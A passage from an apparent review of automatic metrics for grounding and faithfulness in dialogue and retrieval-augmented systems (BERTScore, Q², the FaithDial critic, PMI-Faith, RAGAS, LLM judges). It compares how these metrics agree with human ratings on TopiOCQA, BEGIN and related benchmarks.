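The metric can give a wrong answer a high score when the wrong word is similar in meaning to the right one. Suppose the five shared words in the Barcelona reply match the source perfectly, and "Barcelona" has a similarity of 0.8 to "Madrid", since both are Spanish cities. Precision would be (5 + 0.8)/6, or 0.97. An optional setting gives more weight to rare words, so a mismatch on "Barcelona" lowers the score more than one on "of".

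Raw scores tend to fall in a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate a baseline b, the average score for a million random pairs of sentences, and rescale each score to (score − b)/(1 − b). If b were 0.85, the precision of 0.97 would become 0.78. Rescaling makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't change their order.

Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to compare a text with a human-written one. Chiesurin and colleagues instead use it to compare the reply with the source, which makes it a rough measure of grounding. Katsis and colleagues do both by taking the harmonic mean of three scores: BERTScore precision against the passages, BERTScore recall against a human answer, and ROUGE-L against the same answer. A harmonic mean is pulled toward the lowest score, so scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.25.

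### Entailment models and the FaithDial critic

A natural language inference (NLI) model classifies a pair of texts, a premise and a hypothesis, by whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). To check grounding, researchers use the source as the premise and the reply as the hypothesis. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (*Q2*, 2021) use such a model as a baseline and give a reply 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction.

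In principle, this catches both the Barcelona reply and "Madrid is not the capital of Spain", because the source contradicts them. But "Madrid, home of the Prado museum" could get the neutral score of 0.5 when the source doesn't mention the museum, although under a strict rule it isn't grounded. One-word replies such as "Madrid" are also a problem, as they were for the formal definition of faithfulness.

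Ordinary NLI models learn from pairs of written sentences, not from conversation. Dziri and colleagues trained a classifier, which they call a critic, on the edited dialogues in *FaithDial*. They started with conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia and hired crowd workers to label each reply by the informed speaker, called the wizard. If the passage didn't support part of a reply, the workers replaced that part with information from the passage, which they had to paraphrase rather than copy. If the passage couldn't answer the question, the new reply had to say so and then offer something from the passage. Workers also rewrote vague replies and supported replies that ignored the other speaker. In all, they edited 84.7% of the wizard's replies.

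The critic's training data consist of about 34,000 replies, each paired with its passage:

- About 14,000 original replies that the workers had labeled as hallucinations serve as negative examples.
- About 20,000 replies serve as positive examples. They include the edited replies and the original ones that the passage already supported.

Dziri and colleagues then trained a critic, based on the language model RoBERTa-large, to label a reply as a hallucination or not, given the passage. They report the percentage of a system's replies that the critic labels as hallucinations, so a lower score is better.

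The critic may have learned to recognize tone as well as grounding, because the editing changed both. In one original exchange, a worker said they loved surfing. In the edited version, the speaker is a bot that can't surf and gives a fact about surfers instead. So enthusiastic first-person remarks are common among the negative examples, and some positive examples contain a bot's disclaimers. The passage about surfing doesn't mention a bot, so labeling the edited reply positive applies a looser standard than Dziri and colleagues' own definition. Three new workers also checked 500 edited replies and found that 5.6% were still unsupported, which means some labels are wrong.

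The passages in *FaithDial* average about 27 tokens, so a long page from a manual is unlike anything in the critic's training data. The workers made the edited replies fit the conversation, but the critic's input does not include the conversation. The critic scores the reply as a whole and does not identify the unsupported part.

### Questions and answers with Q²

Honovich and colleagues' metric, Q², tests a reply in smaller pieces. If the source supports the reply, a question about a detail in the reply should have the same answer in both texts. The procedure has five steps:

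1. A program marks the names and noun phrases in the reply.
2. For each marked phrase, a language model writes up to five questions that the phrase should answer. From "coffee is very acidic", it might take "coffee" and write "What is very acidic?"
3. A question-answering model answers each question from the reply itself. If the answer isn't the original phrase, Q² drops the question. It also drops questions with "I" or "you" as the subject and those containing "my" or "your", to avoid checking opinions and personal remarks. In the main version, it keeps the highest-ranked question that remains for each phrase.
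4. The question-answering model answers the remaining questions from the source, or reports that the source has no answer.
5. Q² compares the two answers to each question and averages the results.

Identical answers get 1, and a missing answer gets 0. For other pairs, Q² puts the question in front of each answer and gives both texts to an NLI model, with the source's answer as the premise. Entailment gets 1 and contradiction gets 0, while a neutral verdict gets the word overlap (F1) between the two answers. The NLI model helps with pairs such as "LA" and "Los Angeles", which share no words. Chiesurin and colleagues report scores from both this version and a simpler one that uses only word overlap.

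For "The capital of Spain is Barcelona", the final score depends on which questions the question-generation model produces. One question would probably be "What is the capital of Spain?" The answer is Barcelona in the reply and Madrid in the source, so the pair should get 0. Another question might be "Barcelona is the capital of which country?" A question-answering model could wrongly take "Spain" from the source, and the pair would then get 1.

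If no question survives the filter, Q² gives the whole reply and the source to the NLI model. This may well happen with a one-word reply, since it is hard to write a sensible question from "Madrid" alone.

The task definition in *Q2* includes the dialogue history, but none of these steps uses it. Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023) give an example of the error this can cause in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*. In a reply that calls the film *Home Alone* a comedy, "it" refers to the film. Q² generated the question "What is it called?" The answer from the reply was "comedy" and the answer from the source was "home alone", so Q² rejected a supported reply. Q² can also accept a reply that is only partly supported, if all the questions come from the supported part.

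### How much the source changes the probability

Nandwani and colleagues' own metric, PMI-Faith, doesn't compare words or answers. It uses a language model to measure how much more likely the reply becomes when the model sees the source. For a reply r, a document d and a dialogue history h,

PMI-Faith(r, d, h) = log [P(r | d, h) / P(r | h)].

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, a measure of how strongly two events go together. The top of the ratio is the probability of the reply given the document and the dialogue, and the bottom is its probability given the dialogue alone. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, so the score is the total change in the log probabilities of the reply's tokens when the document is added. A positive score means the document made the reply more likely. The metric needs no special training, and Nandwani and colleagues mainly used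 BLOOM-560m, a small general-purpose model.

Suppose the source gives both Spain's capital and its official language, and the user asks for the capital. The probabilities below are invented.

| Reply | Probability without the source | Probability with the source | Score (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Madrid" | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| "Barcelona" | 0.10 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| "Castellano" | 0.001 | 0.005 | 1.61 |

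The metric scores "Barcelona" appropriately, but it scores "Castellano" higher than "Madrid". The language model gives "Castellano" a very low probability with or without the source, but the source makes it five times as likely. "Madrid" was already likely without the source, so its score could not go above 0.51 even if the source made it certain. A supported reply can therefore get a low score just because the model already gave it a high probability without the source.

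With the history, the model can work out what "it" refers to and interpret a fragment as an answer. But the history appears in both probabilities, so most of the penalty for ignoring the question can cancel out. Nandwani and colleagues define a faithful reply as one that the document and history together entail, which doesn't require the reply to answer the question. Access to the history is necessary but not sufficient for a metric to measure faithfulness in the stricter sense.

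PMI-Faith has no natural cutoff between faithful and unfaithful replies, so Nandwani and colleagues rescale the scores using the lowest and highest values in a development set, then choose the threshold that works best there. They also tested a version without the dialogue history, log P(r | d) − log P(r).

### Splitting a reply into claims

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, use a large language model to check a reply claim by claim. RAGAS first gives the model the question and the reply and asks it to turn each sentence into one or more short statements. It then gives the model the source and the statements, and asks for a brief explanation and a yes-or-no verdict on each. The faithfulness score, which measures grounding, is

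F = |V| / |S|,

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the source supports.

The model might split the reply "Madrid, home of the Prado museum" into "The capital of Spain is Madrid" and "Madrid is home to the Prado museum." If the source supports only the first statement, F is 0.5. A strict rater would fail the whole reply, so F is closer to the scores of the averaging raters in the previous section. F also depends on how finely the model splits the text, because one unsupported statement lowers F less among ten than among two.

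Since the model sees the question when it splits the reply, it can expand "Castellano" into "The capital of Spain is Castellano", which the source doesn't support. This exposes an error that word overlap can't detect, but it works only if the last question is clear on its own. If the user asks "its address?", the model can't tell what "its" means because it doesn't see the earlier turns. A reply that the source supports but that doesn't answer the question, such as "The official language of Spain is Castellano", would still get a perfect score.

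RAGAS measures relevance separately. The language model reads only the reply and writes several questions that the reply might answer. An embedding model turns these questions and the user's real question into vectors, and the relevance score is the average cosine similarity between the generated questions and the real one. The Barcelona reply should score very well, because the obvious question for it is "What is the capital of Spain?", but it would fail on faithfulness, so the two scores are most useful together. The software package *ragR* (2026) still reports both, along with two scores for the retrieved passages. Katsis and colleagues consider the relevance score unsuitable for longer conversations, where the user's question often makes no sense by itself.

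Small changes in the checking step can alter the result. *Ragas* describes a check against the whole retrieved context, but *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) checks each document separately because of limits on input length. If one document gave George Harrison's date of birth and another gave the album's release date, neither document alone would support a claim about his age when it was released.

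A larger change is to accept any claim that the source doesn't contradict. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DeepEval, a tool that works this way. When the researchers gave a system no source, its faithfulness score was 0.978, because there was nothing to contradict its claims. Under this rule, the Prado reply would get a perfect score.

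A reply such as "I don't know" may contain no claims about the subject, which leaves the metric nothing to score. Katsis and colleagues use another language model to detect these "I don't know" replies. Such a reply scores 1 if the passages don't contain the answer and 0 if they do. A reply that gives an answer when the passages don't contain one also scores 0. The ordinary metric applies in all other cases.

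### LLM judges with a rubric

An LLM judge rates the reply directly, following written instructions. Es and colleagues tried a simple version as a baseline for RAGAS. They defined faithfulness as consistency with the source, gave the judge the source and the answer, and asked for a score from 0 to 10. They left out the question, so this judge can assess only grounding. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* has a stricter prompt, in which the judge decides whether the reply uses only knowledge from the passage, a test the Prado reply should fail.

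Katsis and colleagues' main judge receives much more. Its prompt includes the earlier conversation, the current question, the passages, a human-written answer and the reply. The rubric covers three properties:

- faithfulness to the passages and the earlier conversation,
- appropriateness, meaning that the reply addresses everything in the question without adding extra information, and
- completeness, meaning that it includes the relevant information from the passages.

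Four language models act as judges. Each separately compares the reply with the human answer, explains its assessment and rates the reply from 1 to 10. The final score is the median of their ratings, which limits the influence of any one model.

This judge has all the information it needs to assess faithfulness in the stricter sense. It could mark down "Castellano" for not answering the question, even though the word appears in the passage. However, seeing the human answer may lead it to favor replies that resemble that answer over equally good ones. It also combines three properties in a single number, so a 6 could mean that a reply has an unsupported detail, misses part of the question or leaves out a relevant fact.

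## Do metrics and raters put dialogue systems in the same order?

Metrics and raters often put two dialogue systems in the same order when the systems differ widely in quality. But a metric can get the order right for reasons unrelated to grounding, such as reply length. Few dialogue studies have collected both automatic scores and human ratings.

Chiesurin and colleagues have the most useful data, because they applied human ratings and nine metrics to the same four sources of replies. They used the development set of TopiOCQA, which has 205 conversations containing 2,514 questions answerable from Wikipedia. Their trained model was Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which encodes the question with each retrieved passage separately, then uses all the passages to generate a reply. When they gave GPT-3 passages, they used the same retriever. They did not train GPT-3 on TopiOCQA or tune its prompt, because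 they wanted replies like those an ordinary user would get.

### Six pairs of systems

The four sources of replies form six pairs. The last column of the table shows how many of these pairs each score ranks in the same order as the faithfulness ratings. The ratings are percentages of 500 replies from each source, while the metrics cover all 2,514 turns.

| Score | Trained model | GPT-3 with passages | GPT-3 alone | People | Pairs matched |
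|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated plausible | 97.2 | 100.0 | 91.6 | 99.8 | 4 |
| Rated grounded | 62.4 | 46.2 | 22.6 | 98.6 | 6 |
| Rated faithful | 57.8 | 39.6 | 22.0 | 93.0 | – |
| F1 | 55.3 | 37.4 | 33.9 | 70.1 | 6 |
| Exact match | 33.0 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 40.2 | 5 |
| BLEU | 44.7 | 20.0 | 12.7 | 58.6 | 6 |
| ROUGE | 56.3 | 39.0 | 36.4 | 70.8 | 6 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 4 |
| K-F1 | 21.3 | 28.4 | 20.2 | 33.0 | 5 |
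| K-F1++ | 19.0 | 22.6 | 15.7 | 29.3 | 5 |
| FaithDial critic (lower is better) | 55.9 | 63.2 | 59.2 | 20.7 | 5 |
| Q², word overlap | 32.8 | 26.5 | 19.9 | 59.9 | 6 |
| Q², NLI | 35.9 | 29.8 | 24.3 | 63.6 | 6 |

Every metric ranks people above the three machines, so all the metrics agree with the raters on those three pairs. The three pairs among the machines are harder to order, and BERTScore agrees with the raters on only one of them.

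Exact match wrongly puts GPT-3 alone above GPT-3 with passages, but only by 0.9 points, or about 23 replies out of 2,514, which could easily be chance. The critic's error is more serious. Retrieval doubled the share of GPT-3's replies that raters called grounded, but the critic flagged slightly more replies with retrieval than without. It also flagged 20.7% of the human replies, while raters found only 1.4% of them ungrounded.

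Chiesurin and colleagues write that the human ratings differ from the source-based metrics, but later that the raters confirmed what the metrics had shown. Each description fits part of the table. The trained model ranks above GPT-3 with passages on seven of the ten automatic scores, as it does in the human ratings, but below it on K-F1, K-F1++ and BERTScore.

### The gaps between the ratings

The four sources differ by at most 8.4 points on plausibility but by up to 76 points on grounding. GPT-3 with passages beats people on plausibility by one reply out of 500.

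Grounding and faithfulness ratings are much closer to each other. The gap between them is 0.6 points for GPT-3 alone, 4.6 for the trained model, 5.6 for people and 6.6 for GPT-3 with passages. The four sources also rank in the same order on both, so a metric that matches one order matches the other, and these data can't show which property it is tracking.

The gaps may be small partly because the raters checked each reply against the gold passage, which contains the answer. A reply that repeats something from that passage has a good chance of answering the question, so few replies are grounded but irrelevant.

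Groundedness and correctness can differ much more when the source is whatever the system retrieved. *TREC iKAT 2024* (Aliannejadi, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues) reports on a competition for assistants that search on a user's behalf. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was grounded in the retrieved passages and, separately, whether it agreed with a human-written answer. One system scored 85% on groundedness and 3% on correctness because its retriever had found almost nothing relevant, so its replies were mostly grounded in the wrong passages. Across the 19 automatic systems in the main comparison, the published scores give a rank correlation of about −0.54 between groundedness and correctness. No human rated these replies, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a system with a poor retriever would show larger gaps than the small ones on TopiOCQA.

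The gold passage also affects what the grounding scores mean. GPT-3 without a retriever never saw this passage, so its 22.6% is the share of replies that happened to agree with it. GPT-3 often added details that might have been true, but Chiesurin and colleagues left checking them to later work. For the two systems with a retriever, a reply based on another retrieved passage could count as ungrounded even if that passage fully supported it. These ratings therefore reflect the retriever and generator together, so they don't show how closely each generator kept to the evidence it received.

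### Why longer replies score higher

GPT-3 with passages scores higher than the trained model on K-F1 and BERTScore, probably because its replies are longer. They average 24.4 words, compared with 9.1 for the trained model, and a longer reply can cover more of the source.

Suppose the source has 60 words. A nine-word reply made up entirely of words from the source gets a K-F1 of 2 × 9/(9 + 60), or 0.26. A 24-word reply with only 11 words from the source also gets 2 × 11/(24 + 60), or 0.26, even if the other 13 words are invented.

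K-F1++ removes part of this advantage by deleting the question's words from the reply. This lowers the score of GPT-3 with passages by 5.8 points and the trained model's by only 2.3, because the trained model repeats the question less. GPT-3's lead therefore falls from 7.1 points to 3.6. Only the version of GPT-3 with passages outscores the trained model on K-F1++, although Chiesurin and colleagues write that both versions keep the better score. GPT-3 without passages scores below the trained model on both K-F1 and K-F1++.

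BERTScore recall has a similar weakness, because a longer reply offers more possible matches for each word of the source. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* tested BERTScore precision and recall separately against human judgments of whether a passage supported a reply. Precision had a correlation of 0.23 with those judgments, and recall had one of −0.17.

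### Right for the wrong reason

F1, BLEU and ROUGE don't use the passage, yet they agree with the raters on the order of all six pairs. The trained model learned from TopiOCQA's human answers, so its replies resemble the human answers used as the reference. About 65% of its replies are sentence fragments, compared with 57% of the human replies and only 14% of the replies from GPT-3 with passages.

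Length alone limits GPT-3's F1. The human replies average about 11 words. If a 24-word reply contains all 11 words of the human answer, its F1 is 2 × 11/(24 + 11), or 0.63, even if everything it adds is true and the passage supports it.

The pair counts prove little. Ranking the four sources by their share of fragments, which has nothing to do with grounding, matches five of the six pairs, as many as K-F1 or the critic. This ranking gets all three machine pairs right and is wrong only in putting the trained model above people. Ranking the sources by how few of the question's words they repeat gives the same result.

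*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* shows that an order based on human answers can change with the metric. On TopiOCQA, F1 puts FiD far above GPT-3.5, by 58.5 to 34.3, but recall, which ignores extra words, puts GPT-3.5 ahead, by 67.4 to 61.6. The study has no human ratings of FiD to show which order raters would give, although recall agreed with raters better than F1 did on replies from the other models.

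The same study has a stranger result for its four instruction-following models. On TopiOCQA, F1 against the human answer puts them in exactly the same order as K-Precision, the share of a reply's words that occur in the gold passage:

| Model | F1 | Recall | K-Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 43.2 | 52.5 | 86.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.3 | 67.4 | 69.6 |
| Alpaca | 26.7 | 43.4 | 66.8 |
| Llama-2 | 22.8 | 61.4 | 65.4 |

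Recall is the better guide to whether these models answered correctly, and it gives quite a different order. The most likely explanation is that some models give shorter replies. A short reply has fewer words that are missing from the human answer and fewer that are missing from the passage, so F1 can seem to measure grounding when it doesn't. The comparison is imperfect because the models used retrieved passages for the F1 and recall scores but the gold passage for K-Precision.

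Q² is more likely than F1 to have matched the raters for the right reason, because it is the only source-based metric in Chiesurin and colleagues' table that orders every pair of systems as the raters did.

### What four systems can show

With so few systems, even a perfect match between a metric's ranking and the raters' is weak evidence. A metric that ranked the four sources at random would match the raters on all six pairs one time in 24, and on at least five pairs one time in six. If any reasonable metric would put the human replies first, only the three machines are left to rank, and a random order would match the raters' one time in six. With nine metrics in the study, one or two perfect matches could well be luck. F1, BLEU and ROUGE all measure overlap with the same human answers, so their successes aren't independent.

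*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic evaluation, describes larger comparisons in summarization that also found wide confidence intervals around the correlations between metrics and raters.

The raters' order is better supported. With 500 replies per source, each faithfulness percentage has a margin of error of at most about 4 points, and neighboring sources in the ranking are at least 17.6 points apart. Rating only a fifth of the turns therefore probably didn't affect the order, provided the sample was typical.

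A more serious limitation is that Chiesurin and colleagues report only averages. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), on language models that fill gaps in stories, sets out the two calculations that one would want. Let X be a table of human scores and Y a table of metric scores, each with a row for every one of n questions and a column for every system. The system-level correlation is

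r = C(X̄, Ȳ),

where X̄ and Ȳ hold the average of each column and C is a correlation such as Spearman's ρ. The response-level version finds the correlation within each row and then averages over the rows:

r = (1/n) Σ C(Xᵢ, Yᵢ).

The published TopiOCQA figures are column averages, so they allow only the first calculation. The second would help, but it wouldn't rule out an effect of style, because the same systems, each with its own style, appear in every row. A better check would be whether, within one column, the trained model's grounded replies score higher than its ungrounded ones.

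A scorer that agrees well with people on single items may still not rank systems as people do. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) used language models instead of people to label passages as relevant or not, then ranked retrieval systems by those labels. Labels that agreed more closely with the human ones did not always produce a ranking closer to the human one.

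### Later comparisons

Recent studies cover more systems, but they mostly ask raters about other properties. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents that work through conversation, has human ratings of 360 dialogues from 12 combinations of model and agent. It compares these with an LLM judge's scores, using only pairs of systems that the raters scored significantly differently. The judge agreed with the raters on the order of every such pair for naturalness and 84.3% of them for coherence. Agreement on individual dialogues was lower (weighted κ of 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence). Coherence is close to plausibility, so the result doesn't show whether the judge could rank systems by grounding.

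The largest set of human ratings is in *TREC iKAT 2025* (Aliannejadi, Lupart and colleagues, 2026). Assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology rated 23 systems, some built on GPT-5, after each had talked with a simulated user. They rated GPT-4.1 mini without retrieval highest overall. It scored 0.82 for user satisfaction but only 0.47 for trustworthiness, meaning how likely the assessor would be to believe its answers. The four systems without retrieval had the four lowest trust scores. Aliannejadi and colleagues take this as a sign that people notice hallucinations, though assessors may also have distrusted these systems because they had no retrieved passages to cite.

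Across all 23 systems, the rank correlation between human ratings of satisfaction and trust is about 0.43. A metric that perfectly reproduced one of these rankings would do poorly on the other, so saying that a metric agrees with raters means little unless the researchers say what they asked the raters.

Two of the systems also took part in a separate test with fixed conversations and automatic scoring. One used the user's personal details and the other didn't, and the assessors preferred the personalized system, by 0.61 to 0.42. F1, ROUGE-1 and BEM (a trained model that judges whether two answers are equivalent) gave the same order. Two LLM judges and a measure of how many key facts each reply covered gave the opposite order. Aliannejadi and colleagues write that the personalized system was consistently higher on both tests, but their table of response scores contradicts this. One pair can't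 show which metrics are better, especially as the conversations differed between the two tests, but it shows that newer metrics can disagree with assessors even when word-overlap metrics agree with them.

Studies of long written reports, not dialogue, give mixed results for current models. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of agents that research a question and write up the answer, people ranked reports from seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Rubric-based scores ordered 19 of the 21 pairs of models the same way the raters did. But the raters judged accuracy, completeness and formatting together, so much of the agreement could be due to presentation. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), on reports written from retrieved documents, found only a weak correlation between automatic and human scores.

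Comparisons between a small trained model and a wordy GPT-3 are now uncommon. When most competitors are large language models that write in similar ways, a metric is less likely to separate them by style, but the differences it has to detect can also be much smaller. IBM's *MTRAGEval*, a 2026 competition based on the MTRAG conversations, illustrates its scoring method with results for nine older models. With retrieved passages, seven score between 0.51 and 0.53, while the human reference scores 0.81. IBM warns that a large difference in rank may reflect a very small difference in score.

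Competitors can also tune their systems to the kind of metric that ranks them. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes the entry that placed first among 26 teams in writing replies from supplied passages. The entry generated candidate replies with seven language models and had GPT-4o-mini pick one. The competition's score also depends partly on an LLM judge, which may rate a reply highly for the same reasons that GPT-4o-mini picked it. The entry's first place is therefore weaker evidence of how human raters would have ranked it.

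## Can metrics pick out the ungrounded responses one by one?

Automatic metrics can identify many ungrounded replies, but they also wrongly flag a good share of the grounded ones. Early metrics relied heavily on word overlap with the source, so they tended to pass unsupported replies that copied its phrases and fail supported replies that paraphrased it. Later metrics make these errors less often. Most of the evidence comes from dialogue models built between 2019 and 2023, which made unsupported claims far more often than a current assistant would.

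### Early results

Honovich and colleagues tested Q², their question-and-answer metric, on replies from two systems trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. Three of the researchers collected 150 supported and 150 unsupported replies from each system, leaving out supported replies that were only small talk. The three agreed closely on a sample of 100 replies (Fleiss' κ of 0.85).

With a cutoff of 0.5, Q² classified 77.3% of the replies correctly, compared with 65.3% for an entailment model that compared the whole reply with the source and 50% for guessing. Q² flagged 86.7% of the unsupported replies, but also 32.1% of the supported ones.

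False alarms matter more when unsupported replies are rare. If an assistant gave 1,000 replies, 50 of them unsupported, and the error rates stayed the same, Q² would flag about 43 of the unsupported replies and 305 of the supported ones. Only about one flag in eight would be correct.

The same metric, Q², looks nearly perfect at ranking whole systems. Honovich and colleagues simulated systems in which 5% to 25% of replies were unsupported, and Q² had an average rank correlation of 0.98 with the true order. Even plain word overlap with the source reached 0.88.

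Q² handles paraphrases better than earlier question-based metrics because its entailment step can match answers that are worded differently. When the researchers replaced that step with word overlap, Q² passed only 55.2% of the supported replies instead of 67.9%, though it caught slightly more of the unsupported ones (91%).

Small talk still caused errors. One system said that purple was its favorite color and, in line with the source, that purple lies between red and blue. Q² generated the question "What is purple?", extracted "my favorite color" as the reply's answer, and found a different answer in the source. Its filter removes questions that contain "my", but not answers that do.

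On 260 replies from Topical-Chat, Q² had a rank correlation of 0.46 with human ratings, compared with 0.39 for METEOR, a word-matching metric. The raters judged how well each reply used the supplied facts, which is only a rough stand-in for grounding because a reply can use one fact well and invent another.

A much simpler measure, the share of a reply's words that occur in the source, did better in another test. In *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021), raters scored 100 replies from each of six systems on a scale from 1 to 5. The word-overlap measure had a correlation of 0.83 with ratings of support, compared with 0.68 for an entailment model. Neither measure correlated much with ratings of relevance (0.05 and 0.01).

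The figure of 0.83 probably overstates how well word matching works. The sources were usually a sentence or two long, and the systems' average support ratings ranged from 2.48 to 4.64. Some of the better systems had also learned to reuse the source's words. Counting copied words could therefore distinguish those systems from the others without distinguishing good replies from bad ones within a single system.

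### The BEGIN benchmark

Dziri and colleagues built the Benchmark for Evaluation of Grounded Interaction (BEGIN) partly because earlier comparisons used only a few hundred examples. Its 2022 version has 12,288 replies from four systems: GPT-2, T5, DoHA and a version of T5 with controls that steer it toward the source. The researchers trained each system separately on Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat.

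Three annotators saw each reply with its source and the previous turn. They labeled the reply fully attributable, not attributable or generic, and the majority label counted. The researchers dropped replies on which all three annotators disagreed. Krippendorff's α was 0.7. About 70% of the replies were not attributable, 24% were fully attributable and 6% were generic.

Dziri and colleagues then trained two language models to assign the three labels, using several training sets. The scores below are F1 percentages, averaged equally over the labels.

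| Training data | T5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (general sentence pairs) | 34.6 | 36.4 |
| DNLI (sentence pairs from dialogue) | 25.6 | 27.2 |
| AugWow (synthetic dialogue replies) | 37.8 | 29.7 |
| BEGIN-Adversarial | 45.9 | 41.1 |
| MNLI, then BEGIN-Adversarial | 45.3 | 45.2 |

The researchers made BEGIN-Adversarial, a set of about 8,000 examples. They produced unsupported replies by, for example, swapping the subject and object of a source sentence, replacing names, or negating a human reply. Training classifiers on the set helped, but none scored above 46%. The highest precision of any classifier was 50.5%, while individual annotators matched the majority label with over 95% precision.

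The gap is real but smaller than these numbers suggest. Each annotator's own vote helped decide the majority. The F1 average also gives generic replies a third of the weight, although they are only 6% of the data. For the models trained on MNLI or DNLI, the researchers counted a "neutral" output as "generic". But an entailment model should also label an invented detail neutral if the source doesn't mention it, so a correct output could count as a mistake.

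Dziri and colleagues also tested metrics that give a score instead of a label, including Q², BERTScore and several measures of word overlap with the source, and found three faults.

The researchers sorted replies by how much text they copied word for word. On every metric, unsupported replies with long copied passages scored higher on average than supported paraphrases. Only Q² still clearly separated supported from unsupported replies among the paraphrases.

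**Long sources.** The sources average 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU-DoG and 271 in Topical-Chat. On the two corpora with long sources, supported replies got nearly the same scores as unsupported ones. For word-overlap F1, this is partly because a long source lowers the score of even a fully copied reply. A 20-word reply copied entirely from a 27-word source scores 2 × 20/(20 + 27), or 0.85, but the same reply copied from a 271-word source scores only 0.14. That doesn't explain why Q² also separated them poorly. The corpora also differ in subject and style, so comparing only three of them can't establish how much of the problem is due to length.

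A generic reply such as "I don't know about that" is harmless, but the overlap and similarity metrics gave such replies a lower median score than fabrications. Q² did not distinguish between the two. A developer who used one of these scores to choose between replies could end up with a system that makes up an answer instead of saying it doesn't know.

### What later metrics fixed

*TRUE* (2022), a comparison of metrics, was more encouraging. It found that large entailment models and question-based metrics did well across tasks and datasets. The benchmark has 11 datasets from four tasks, including dialogue, each with yes-or-no human labels (*WeCheck*, 2022). It scores metrics by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen supported text scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best metric was an entailment model with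 11 billion parameters.

The dialogue part of TRUE was easier than BEGIN in at least one way. *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* (2023) notes that TRUE uses an earlier version of BEGIN, which Honovich and colleagues describe as based on Wizard of Wikipedia. That version therefore didn't include the two corpora with long sources. TRUE's yes-or-no labels also have no separate category for generic replies. Still, the success of the 11-billion-parameter model counts against the doubt Dziri and colleagues expressed, after comparing two much smaller models, that larger models alone would solve the problem.

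Nandwani and colleagues used the later version of BEGIN to test PMI-Faith, which measures how much the source raises a reply's probability. They treated fully attributable replies as grounded, and generic and unsupported replies as ungrounded. They set each metric's cutoff on BEGIN's development set. The first two columns of figures below show how often each metric was right about each class. The second of these columns is calculated from the published precision and recall and the 23.3% share of grounded replies.

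| Metric | Grounded replies passed | Other replies flagged | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the source | 79% | 64% | 0.531 | 0.804 |
| BERTScore | 67% | 76% | 0.546 | 0.796 |
| FaithDial critic | 49% | 93% | 0.573 | 0.712 |
| Q² | 74% | 79% | 0.610 | 0.795 |
| PMI-Faith without the conversation | 70% | 85% | 0.643 | 0.861 |
| PMI-Faith | 82% | 84% | 0.697 | 0.907 |

PMI-Faith did best overall. Its rank correlation with the human labels was 0.60, against 0.45 for Q². Including the conversation in the input helped, as the two bottom rows show. Word overlap classified only 67.7% of the replies correctly, which is worse than rejecting every reply (76.7%). These F1 scores cover one class, so they can't be compared with the 46% in BEGIN's own tests, which is an average over three.

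The critic caught the most ungrounded replies, but it also rejected half of the grounded ones. Its results varied enormously between corpora:

| F1 on replies from | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial critic | 0.794 | 0.156 | 0.039 |
| Q² | 0.705 | 0.543 | 0.487 |
| PMI-Faith | 0.771 | 0.663 | 0.584 |

The critic was trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, and that training was almost useless on the other two corpora. PMI-Faith's performance dropped much less, so it partly fixed the problem with long sources. It did not fix the problem with generic replies, because Nandwani and colleagues counted rejecting them as correct. Newer evaluations such as MTRAG detect "I don't know" replies in a separate step, which avoids the problem without fixing the metric.

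### High scores for poor replies

A metric can measure grounding correctly and still give a useless reply a high score. Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, note that a system can maximize an entailment score by reciting the whole source, whatever the user said. They rescaled the scores so that reciting the source got 1 and a reply from a model that never saw it got 0. On that scale, human replies averaged 0.19, while an ordinary T5 model trained on the same conversations got 0.64.

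They also built an editor that revised a model's plan for each reply to raise two automatic scores, one for entailment and one for fit with the conversation. In the version with the largest gain, the entailment score rose from 0.54 to 0.80. Raters judged 83% of the replies grounded before editing and 87% after, while their ratings of fit fell from 0.75 to 0.72. The entailment score also rose in the other two versions, but the share of replies that raters judged grounded fell by one or two percentage points. The raters saw only 100 examples, so they could have missed a small improvement, but the automatic scores had suggested a large one.

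In *CHARP*, Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with the FaithDial critic. They rewrote 1,080 FaithDial examples so that each source held a relevant fact and a distracting one, and wrote a good answer for each example. In the harder of two versions, the system needs the earlier conversation to choose the right fact. For example, a user mentions a sister who works at a bakery in France and later asks where else she could work. The source gives the number of bakeries in France and in Germany, and the human-written answer suggests Germany.

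The critic flagged 16% of the human-written answers as hallucinations. It flagged only 0.6% of the replies that GODEL, a dialogue model trained on FaithDial, gave on the harder version. Yet human judges found that 13% of those replies properly addressed the user. Most of the others repeated the distracting fact, alone (31%) or along with the relevant one (36%).

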